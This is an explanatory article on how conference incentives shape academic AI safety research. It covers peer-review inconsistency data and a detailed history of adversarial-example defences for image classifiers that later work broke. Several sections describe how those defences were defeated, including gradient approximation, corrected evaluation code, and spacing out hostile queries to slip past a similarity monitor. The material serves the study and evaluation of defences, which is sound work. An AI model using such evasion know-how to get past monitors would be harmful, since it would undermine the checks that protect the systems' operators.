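# Novelty, benchmark scores and conference deadlines in academic AI safety research

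## How machine learning research is published and what it rewards

AI safety research is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It covers the robustness of models against faulty or hostile inputs, the prevention of misuse, and the risk that people lose control of very capable systems. Companies do a good deal of this research, and university researchers do much of the rest. University researchers mostly publish at the same few large yearly conferences as other machine learning researchers: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A safety paper there competes with papers on every other branch of machine learning, and acceptance counts towards its authors' degrees, jobs and grants.

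Critics argue that the conferences favour work that looks new, that raises a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or methods), and that a small team can finish between two deadlines. They say academics pick safety problems that fit these demands and neglect harder ones that matter more. Other researchers reply that the same pressures keep safety work concrete and checkable. The dispute depends partly on how conferences choose papers, which conference organisers have studied.

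### Why conferences carry more weight than journals

In computer science, including machine learning, researchers usually publish their finished work as a conference paper. In most other sciences, they give a talk at a conference and publish the finished work in a journal. Computing departments have had to explain this difference to colleagues in other fields for decades. In 1999, the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and research laboratories, did so in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. It said that conferences published papers in about seven months, while journals took one to two years. Conferences also provided four or five evaluations of each paper, compared with two or three at a journal, and a chance to present the work to peers. The association acknowledged that conference papers had a tight page limit and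 that researchers had little time to polish them.

The same memo includes an argument by the computer scientist Fred Brooks that still explains a lot about machine learning papers. Any newly discovered fact about nature is a contribution, however small, but computer scientists mostly study things they have built. Since anyone can build something new, a researcher must show that the new thing is better. The association used "better" broadly, to include things that were faster, more general, or able to do what no earlier system could. In machine learning, the quickest way to show that something is better is a higher score on a benchmark that other people already use.

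Conferences remain the primary venue for computing research and are "on par with or preferred to journals", according to the association's current advice, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025). Swarthmore's computer science department sends that advice to the college's tenure committee along with a candidate's file, under its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*.

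### One paper's way through the cycle

Suppose a doctoral student has a new way to detect deceptive answers from a language model and wants to publish it at NeurIPS. The student will probably aim for the main track, which takes most papers. (A track is a part of a conference with its own call for papers, criteria and reviewers.) The main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) allows nine pages of text and figures, with proofs and further experimental detail in appendices. Authors leave their names off, fill in a checklist on reproducibility and ethics, and choose a contribution type such as "theory" or "negative results". If a paper breaks the format, the organisers may reject it without review. This is called a desk rejection.

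About three reviewers read the paper and write separate reports. They are researchers too, often with their own submissions in the same round. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reports and tells the authors which points might change the outcome. The authors answer in a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters per review. They may describe new results but may not upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that 43.59% of papers at ICLR 2022 had a higher score after the rebuttal. The reviewers and area chair then confer in private. The area chair proposes a decision, and more senior organisers check it against decisions on similar papers.

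In 2021 the NeurIPS review process took four months, from 28 May to 28 September. In 2025 the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions passed 30,000 in 2026.

Authors usually revise a rejected paper and send it to the next conference. This yearly round of fixed deadlines and resubmissions is the conference cycle. In 2014, the deadline for AAAI, another large AI conference, fell only six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS had rejected that year and found 680 of them online. Of these, 427 had appeared at another venue, including 72 at AAAI, 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS. The formal model in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference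 Peer Review* (2023) also predicts that authors whose papers exceed a certain quality will keep resubmitting until a conference accepts them. In the model, capping the number of attempts does not change that quality threshold.

### What reviewers score

NeurIPS reviewers grade a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality means technical soundness and support for the claims. Clarity covers the writing and whether an expert could reproduce the work. Significance is about whether others will use or build on the results, and originality is about whether the paper offers new insights, tasks, methods or combinations of methods. Reviewers then give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and state how confident they are. No formula turns the four grades into the overall score, so each reviewer decides how much weight to give originality relative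 to soundness.

NeurIPS has loosened the wording of its review criteria since 2014. That year, under significance, it asked reviewers whether a paper advanced the state of the art (the best result so far) "in a demonstrable way". In 2026 it asks whether a paper advances understanding or knowledge in a demonstrable way. Its 2026 handbook tells reviewers that originality does not necessarily require an entirely new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. In the handbook, NeurIPS also urges area chairs to encourage risk and to remember that new approaches cannot match the best scores at first. The organisers probably would not write this if reviewers already behaved that way. The instructions are evidence only of what the organisers want, so they do not show how far reviewers follow them.

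### Two meanings of "novelty bias"

People who complain of a novelty bias in peer review can mean nearly opposite things. Some mean that reviewers insist on a visible new element, such as a new training method or a new attack, and so see no contribution in a careful test of an old method. Authors certainly advertise newness. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, report that the frequency of the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" in biomedical abstracts rose by 2,500% or more between 1974 and 2014. Other people mean that reviewers mark down ideas that depart far from what they know. Both complaints can be right, if reviewers like some novelty but dislike a lot of it.

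An experiment in medicine found roughly that pattern. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at an American medical school for research on endocrine-related disease. It drew 150 short proposals, and they recruited 142 faculty members to evaluate 15 each, assigned at random, which made 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. Evaluators did not know whose proposals they were reading, and they scored the likely impact from 1 to 10. To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian tag every proposal with standard medical subject terms, then calculated the share of possible pairs among each proposal's terms that had never occurred together in the published literature.

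Scores fell by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64) from the least to the most novel proposal. Almost all of the drop came from the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, scores rose with novelty.

The study's evidence is weaker than its sample size suggests. The researchers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they had to control statistically for its other features, and they had the data to do that for only 689 of the pairs. They also could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse investments on average. Unlike a grant proposal, which describes planned work, a conference paper includes results that may reassure a sceptic. I would tentatively expect the same shape of curve in machine learning, but not necessarily an effect of the same size.

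### Two committees, the same papers

Whether a paper is accepted depends on which reviewers it gets, as well as on what reviewers favour on average. NeurIPS measured this effect in 2014, when programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment, by which time the conference had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two years.

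| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Repeating the review process would replace about half of the accepted papers, and the conference's growth had not visibly worsened this. The 2014 figure is uncertain because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the share that would be accepted again at 38% to 62%. Many of the disagreements were also mild. When the 2021 chairs asked area chairs and senior area chairs about them, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. The two committees agreed least on which papers to select for special presentation.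 They picked 29 and 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores. They split each score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, a part for how harsh the reviewer generally is, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's view of that paper. With harshness removed, the common part and the specific part had almost the same variance (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. After seven years, the scores of accepted papers had no detectable correlation with their citations (0.05), and those of rejected papers had a weak one (0.22). Citations are a rough measure of worth, but the pattern suggests that reviewers can recognise a poor paper and have trouble telling a good one from a very good one. Cortes and Lawrence did not want to remove all the variation, because inconsistent mistakes at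 least do not shut out the same kind of paper every time.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, fitted a simulation to both experiments. In it, a paper from the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance. The chance is 51% for a paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25%, 74% for one between the top 3% and the top 10%, and 98% for one in the best 0.5%, though only 37% of that last group receive special presentation. For someone choosing a project, this means that improving a poor paper to a decent one greatly raises its chance of acceptance. Spending another year turning a good paper into an outstanding one raises that chance less and adds an uncertain chance of honours, and the same year could have produced another good paper.

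### An illustration: six short projects or one long one

Suppose, for illustration, that every submission has a 25% chance of acceptance, close to the NeurIPS rate, and that authors try three conferences before giving up. A paper is rejected all three times with probability 0.75³, or about 42%, so it has about a 58% chance of being accepted. Six four-month projects fit into two years and would yield about 3.5 accepted papers on average (6 × 0.58), compared with at most one from a single two-year project. Some of the later attempts would fall after the two years are over.

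Six short projects are also less risky than one long one. If any project, short or long, has a 42% chance of failing, the chance that all six short projects fail is 0.42⁶, or under 1%. The long project leaves its author with nothing 42% of the time, which is alarming for a student who needs papers to graduate.

The experiments show that tries are not quite independent, though the calculation treats them as if they were. A paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. With a 25% chance on the first try and 15% on each of the next two, the overall chance of getting in falls to 46%, and the six projects yield about 2.7 papers. However, authors improve papers between tries. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports that papers online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline, many of them probably rejected elsewhere, had higher acceptance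 rates than newer ones. Revision may explain this, or authors may abandon their weaker papers instead of resubmitting them.

Quality matters more than either correction. In the simulation, a paper in the bottom half has a 5% chance of acceptance per submission, which rises to 14% over three submissions. Six such papers yield 0.9 acceptances on average, fewer than one long project that is sure to get in. With a 51% chance per submission, six papers yield 5.3 acceptances. Researchers therefore have an incentive to do competent work that takes four months, rather than poor work.

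Resubmission also has to take little work. If each one takes a month, a project takes about 5.3 months on average and two years yield 2.6 papers. A public rejection can also hurt a paper's reputation. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found that 28.4% of surveyed authors said they sometimes avoid conferences such as ICLR that publish rejected submissions with their reviews. More than half of these said they feared that later reviewers would hold the rejection against the paper.

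Even with these changes, a long project would not yield more papers than several short ones, but it could be rated higher if papers were counted differently. A two-year project may produce papers along the way, although NeurIPS forbids "thin slicing", which means submitting several very similar papers in the hope that one gets in. A hiring committee may also value one influential paper above four ordinary ones. The Computing Research Association urged committees in 1999 to judge impact, but in 2021 Cortes and Lawrence still saw a danger that the number of papers at top conferences was becoming a proxy for a researcher's quality, in company performance reviews as well as in universities.

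### Why effort follows the measure

A committee can care sincerely about importance and still reward the count, because the count is what it can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the consequences for an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. In the simplest case there are two tasks. The worker puts effort t₁ into one and t₂ into the other, and the employer sees a noisy measure of each, x₁ and x₂. The wage is

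w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β,

where β is a fixed salary and α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates. The worker's cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so an hour is equally tiring wherever it goes. If the employer has no measure of the second task, α₂ is zero, and any bonus on the first task draws hours away from the second.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which opponents expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may neglect quality and the care of their machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract can be a flat salary, even when one task is easy to measure. They also showed that an employer can gain by giving the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

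In research, producing accepted papers is much easier to measure than choosing a problem that matters or finding out whether a safety method still works two years later. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits academia imperfectly, because its employer sets all the rates of pay, while an academic answers to conferences, funders and hiring committees at once, and none of these can switch to a flat salary on its own.

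Their worker also responds to pay. Smaldino and McElreath wanted to know whether research could deteriorate even if nobody responded to incentives and nobody cheated. They simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort e between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work: the chance of starting a study in any period is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Positive results on new hypotheses always get published and negative ones never do. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes. With the power to detect a true effect fixed at 80%, their equations give these figures:

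| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 (the minimum) | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In a simulation of competing laboratories, careless ones publish more, so more new laboratories inherit their methods, and over a million periods effort falls towards the minimum. This can happen even if every researcher is sincere, because students learn the habits of the laboratories that prospered.

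In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found one coding error, which had kept laboratories from acting on their evolved tendency to replicate. With the error corrected, replication spreads until nearly all studies are replications, then declines once careless new work is rewarded more, and effort still collapses as it did in the original.

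The simulation shows that such a decline is possible, but it contains no data on machine learning. Machine learning papers often report a method and its score, with no hypothesis that is simply true or false. Computing researchers also have a tradition of sharing their software, which makes a doubtful result easier to check than one from a biology laboratory. Checking may not be enough by itself. When Smaldino and McElreath made half of all simulated studies replications and set the penalty for a failed replication at the value of 100 papers, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

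## 2013–2024: Defences for image classifiers

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a neural network labelled correctly, changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and got wrong labels from the network. Researchers call inputs designed to cause such mistakes adversarial examples. Later papers presented them as a danger to self-driving cars, face recognition and malware filters, though Szegedy's group had not been thinking about security. Adversarial examples gave AI safety research one of its first problems with a clear score. Other researchers later retested the published defences, which left an unusually good record of how long the results lasted.

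### The rules and the score

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the standard one for images, the attacker may change a test image into any image that is close enough to it, which usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a fixed amount, ε (epsilon). On CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, so a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may become anything from 92 to 108. Most defence papers also assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the network.

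Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f(x′) is the label the network gives and the double bars stand for the largest change to any pixel value. Nobody can try every x′. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a program that searches for a damaging change, and count the images that the network still labels correctly. A better attack can only lower that number, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

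Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, measured two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

| Training | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 42.67% | 2.25% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 81.32% | 51.59% |

The weaker attack uses only the network's outputs, while the stronger one uses its internal workings. The ordinary network classifies 9,307 of 10,000 images correctly with no attack and 225 under the stronger attack. A researcher who ran only the weaker attack would have measured the network's robust accuracy as 43%. The second network had adversarial training, in which a program attacks the network at each step and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels.

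These rules suited short papers. An author could add a new component to a standard network, train it on a public dataset, run a few known attacks and report a higher number. The work didn't require protecting a real system or recruiting people for an experiment. Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors, who proposed the score in 2014, had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty recent papers that followed nearly the same rules, and took this as a sign of how much a measurable goal helps follow-up work. The score had a serious flaw, because the people who built a defence also chose the attacks that tested it, and a weak attack gave them a better result.

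### Nine defences from one conference

The remedy is adaptive evaluation, which means testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and adjusts to it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, did this for the nine defences accepted at ICLR that year that claimed white-box robustness based on experiments. They left out two accepted defences that offered mathematical proofs and one that assumed a less informed attacker, so the nine were most of the defences at that conference.

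Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for example by rounding the pixels or altering the image at random. The standard attacks then failed, although the damaging images were still there. Athalye and his co-authors substituted a smooth approximation for the part that blocked the gradient, or averaged over the randomness, and kept to the limits that each defence's authors had set. They defeated six defences completely and one partly. These are the cases for which they give both the original figure and their own:

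| Defence | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Coarse coding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards typical images | 46% | 9% |
| A variant of adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Ordinary adversarial training, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy under attack. The coarse coding defence also included adversarial training, but its network kept only 30%, so coarse coding had made a working defence worse. The combined network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a strong one. In the original paper, coarse coding had appeared to raise accuracy to 80%.

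The authors of the random resizing defence had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye's team carried it out.

### Better guidance, and thirteen more failures

The following year, several leading researchers on both attacks and defences published advice on how to test a defence properly, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They advised authors to state a precise threat model, assume the attacker knows the defence, design attacks specifically against it, and release the code and the trained network. They also listed simple checks that expose a broken test. A larger ε should make attacks more successful, a many-step attack should beat a single-step one, and accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when ε is very large. They warned that a worthless defence could still pass every item on the list.

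Practice did change. The share of defences whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They then examined thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. By their own account, three of the thirteen papers still had no adaptive test. For six of the image defences the figures are directly comparable:

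| Defence | Idea | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine many networks with different tasks | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to differ in their errors | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blend the image with others before labelling it | about 57% | 43.9% |
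| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete pixels and rebuild the image | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train a separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr's team chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all published defences. However, they reported every defence they selected, including those that kept some robustness.

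Some of the original tests had failed for mundane reasons. The main attacks on the ensemble diversity defence had run for only ten steps. Larger steps alone cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero. The network used with mixup inference already scored 42.5% without the defence, which added about one percentage point. Adding either k-Winners-Take-All or ME-Net to adversarial training produced a weaker network than adversarial training alone.

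The failure of asymmetrical adversarial training is harder to blame on carelessness. The defence was simple, its developers had built a sensible adaptive attack to test it, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. But the attack was optimised for a slightly different goal from the one that mattered, so it wasted part of the change it was allowed to make to the image.

Another attempted fix was to stop authors from choosing the attacks used to test their own defences. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. Later that year, Croce and other colleagues launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed ε. This makes scores comparable and prevents authors from ranking highly by using weak attacks. RobustBench excludes networks that use randomness or hide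 the gradient, because a fixed attack can make these defences look stronger than they are. Tramèr's team and AutoAttack's developers tested four of the same defences. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the team's hand-designed attacks succeeded fully. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many defences that detect and reject suspicious images. Tramèr's team argued that no automatic test would be enough, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops only that attack.

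According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the stricter standard has greatly reduced the number of poor defences that gain attention.

### Sabre

Some flawed defences still passed peer review. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre, which filters noise out of an image before a network labels it. In the paper's tests, the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time at ε = 8/255, compared with 29% for the previous best defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of the evaluation code and reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. The original line had replaced a useful gradient with a much poorer one, so the attacks in the original test had little information about how to alter an image to fool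 the network.

The paper itself contained two warning signs. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre scored 83.57% with no attack and 95.68% under one of the attacks, although an attack should not raise accuracy. Its reported accuracy was also about 93% at ε = 0.5, which lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey, after which no network can do better than guess. Carlini gave the 2019 checklist and parts of the paper to GPT-4, a language model, and it identified both problems.

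The Sabre team replied that their filter is stronger when there is more noise, which could explain the better scores under attack. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They also revised the code three times, adding or removing parts that the paper had not described. Carlini defeated each revision with another one-line change, except that in one version, rounding pixels to black or white gave some protection on handwritten digits, an effect researchers had known about since 2017.

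Carlini attributes the acceptance to reviewers being more tempted by a claim of near-perfect robustness than by a marginal gain. His explanation is plausible, and he has broken many defences, but he offers no data on how reviewers choose.

### Did the score measure a real danger?

Even a correctly measured robust accuracy might not matter much. Gilmer and colleagues examined the attacks that defence papers cited as motivation and found none that required the attacker to make an unnoticeable change. The favourite example was a stop sign altered subtly to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers also want the stream to evade detection. Spammers write their messages from scratch and are not limited to making small changes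 to a random email.

Gilmer's team tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits by changing only the background pixels of the images, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits stayed readable, but the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random straight line across the image also caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries.

They also noted that a defence can make a system easier to attack. An attacker may simply submit ordinary images until the network gets one wrong, and many defences increase ordinary errors. In the measurements by Eykholt's team, adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered images from 6.93% to 17.40%. If a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker using the stronger attack, and every error costs the same, the two networks are equally accurate when

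93.07(1 − p) + 2.25p = 82.60(1 − p) + 51.59p,

which gives p ≈ 0.175. Adversarial training pays off in that system only if more than about one input in six is an attack. Gilmer's team cite a similar calculation for another defence, with a break-even point of 7.1%. Some errors cost far more than others, of course, and one successful attack on a bank or a hospital could justify many ordinary mistakes.

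Goodfellow was a co-author of this critique but disagreed with parts of it. He thought small changes were still useful for basic research, because they could reveal how neural networks work and might help with security later. The following year, Carlini and colleagues accepted that the threat model was highly limited, but argued that a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly also fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. Robustness to small changes would then be necessary for security, though not sufficient. An adversarial search can also find very rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

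These arguments justify studying the toy problem, but they give less support to the hope, which was part of the original motive, that solving it would solve others. Gilmer's team observed in 2018 that the best methods trained directly on the score, and that the gains did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, reporting that adversarial training still works but scales poorly to larger models, does not transfer between threat models and reduces ordinary accuracy.

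### Reviewers who trust too little

By 2024 some researchers thought the correction had gone too far. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers came to expect a nearly perfect defence, secure even against attacks not yet invented, while accepting attack papers with implausible assumptions. One such paper, on a hospital system that flags improper access to patient records, assumed that a doctor or nurse could obtain full details of the detection model, which would itself be a serious security breach.

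As evidence, Eykholt's team counted the papers on this kind of attack at two large security conferences in 2023, IEEE Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, and found 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers. They also describe two papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one called the defence a clever way of hiding the gradient, without presenting an attack that worked. A reviewer of the other asked for adaptive tests, which the authors had already done. When they asked how to design better ones, they got no answer.

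The count is suggestive, but it includes attacks on systems other than image classifiers and covers only accepted papers. Without the number of submissions, it is impossible to tell whether reviewers were harsh, few defences were submitted, or few of those submitted were good. AI-Guardian, a defence that IEEE Security and Privacy accepted in 2023, turned out to have a flawed evaluation, as did Sabre a year later. The conference may therefore have been too lenient with some defences and too harsh with others. Reviewers rarely have time to run the code, so they have to judge from the text whether a stronger attack exists, and they can wrongly accept or reject a defence as a result.

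Eykholt's team also think the standard rules discourage useful work, because a defender may change only the network and not the system around it. They tried a simple monitor that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when two are suspiciously alike. The stronger attack eventually beat the adversarially trained network in all 100 trials without the monitor, but in only 7 with it. Hiding the attack among ordinary images raised that to 25 trials with 35 harmless rounds between hostile ones, and to nearly all of them with longer gaps. The monitor would fail a strict adaptive evaluation, but it would slow an attacker down and give operators time to respond.

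### Weak tests, a hard problem and pressure to publish

Weak testing is certainly part of the explanation for this history, but the history does not prove that conferences reward flashy, unreliable work. Tramèr's team needed no new techniques to defeat the thirteen defences, and authors could have found several of the faults by running their own attacks for longer. Lack of time is only a partial excuse, because Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as evaluating them, and the original authors already had working code. They may have lacked the skill or the desire to attack their own work.

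The problem is also very hard, because a single permitted change to an image that fools the classifier is enough to defeat a defence. Asymmetrical adversarial training failed even though its authors were careful, and the approach that has held up best is still far from a solution. Many of these defences would probably have failed even if their authors had had unlimited time and no need to publish. Safety methods for language models have since run into similar problems.

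Pressure to publish would explain some of the evidence well, but not all of it. Several accepted papers added a new component to adversarial training and reported a large gain, when the component had made it worse. Reviewers who wanted novelty and a higher score would have found such papers attractive. But ICLR also accepted the paper that tested its variant properly and claimed only 16%. ICML published the refutation of the ICLR defences within months, and NeurIPS published the refutation of the thirteen, so researchers could also earn credit by showing that accepted work was wrong. None of these studies compared conference papers with defences developed without deadlines, so they can't show how much of the failure was due to the conference cycle.

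## 2018–2022: Critiques of benchmark and novelty culture in machine learning

Weak testing was also a problem outside defences for image classifiers. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups of researchers criticised how machine learning as a whole chose, tested and rewarded its papers. Most were not writing about safety, but people later borrowed their points in arguments over academic safety research. Some critics relied only on personal experience, while others published counts and measurements.

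### Gains that nobody traced

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four faults they thought were becoming more common: presenting guesses as explanations, failing to identify which part of a method produced its gain, using mathematics to impress, and choosing exaggerated names, such as "reading comprehension" for predicting answers on one dataset. They took several of their examples from their own papers.

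The failure to trace gains has most to do with novelty. A new method usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. To learn which change matters, researchers can run an ablation study, in which they remove the changes one at a time and measure again. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that many authors skipped this step because peer review puts "a premium on technical novelty", and a method with three new components looks more impressive than one with a single component that works. They cited a re-test of a series of published improvements to neural networks, which found that the gains had come from better tuning of settings. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

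Mathematics can serve the same purpose. An experienced colleague once advised Lipton to put more equations in a draft, because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm, included a theorem about a simpler kind of problem than the algorithm was meant for, and other researchers later found an error in the proof.

Lipton and Steinhardt picked these cases as illustrations and did not count how often the faults occurred, so they could not show that the faults were spreading. They called their account of the causes speculative. They also took seriously the argument that a fast, untidy process may find good ideas sooner than a careful one. For example, the 2012 paper that set off the deep learning boom combined several techniques without ablations, and some proved unnecessary, but the result was so important and the experiments needed so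 much computation that waiting for ablations may not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt replied that most checks take only a few extra days. They suggested that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" A reviewer would have to answer yes if they preferred a paper with three untested components to one with a single component and two negative results.

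### Two months to the next deadline

In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, published early in 2020, Yoshua Bengio put more of the blame on conference deadlines. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who sat on the ICLR board and advised NeurIPS, published at enough conferences to face a deadline about every two months. Students sometimes asked him, two months before a deadline, for an idea they could finish in time. He guessed that doctoral students were graduating with at least 50% more papers than 20 or 30 years earlier, and thought many of these papers contained errors or added little. After acceptance, authors often moved on to the next paper without fixing the last. Bengio wanted a journal to do the reviewing, and conferences to choose from the papers it accepted.

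His evidence is his own experience as a well-placed observer, and he did not compare rushed work with unrushed work. The students' request is still useful evidence, because they had chosen the date before they had a question. It is also what we would expect when projects are short.

### What influential papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, replaced anecdotes with a count. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each. In more than 3,500 sentences, they recorded every quality that the authors presented as desirable, and arrived at 59 such values. These were the most common:

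| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Novelty mostly meant a new method or theorem. Very few papers claimed credit for applying an existing method to a new area. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no societal need that the work might serve, and only 4% made a rigorous case for a link between the work and such a need. Ninety-eight percent mentioned no possible harm, even though the sample included work on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

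Judging what a sentence praises is partly subjective. Pairs of readers agreed 87% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.45, where 1 is perfect). The sample also consists of the papers the field admired most, which may differ from what it usually published. Birhane's team had no rejected papers for comparison, so they could not tell whether stressing performance helps a paper get accepted. Authors who propose a faster or more accurate method have to report its performance anyway, so the 96% is less surprising than the fact that almost none of the papers discussed harm.

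### Tests of "general" ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues questioned the construct validity of benchmarks, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, in arbitrary rooms such as the Carrot Room. Raji's team saw a similar claim in two famous benchmarks: ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks whose creators offered it as a test of general language understanding.

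GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them for practical matters such as licensing, file format and whether models still had room to improve. They did not base the choice on a theory of language. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Yet in 2021 Microsoft described a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, as a milestone toward general AI.

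Raji's team did not oppose benchmarks as such, but thought the trouble began when researchers used them for something as vague as "understanding". In the 1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA had promoted shared tests in speech recognition and translation to counter impressive theories that did not work. Those earlier tests had a definite practical task, such as transcribing speech correctly.

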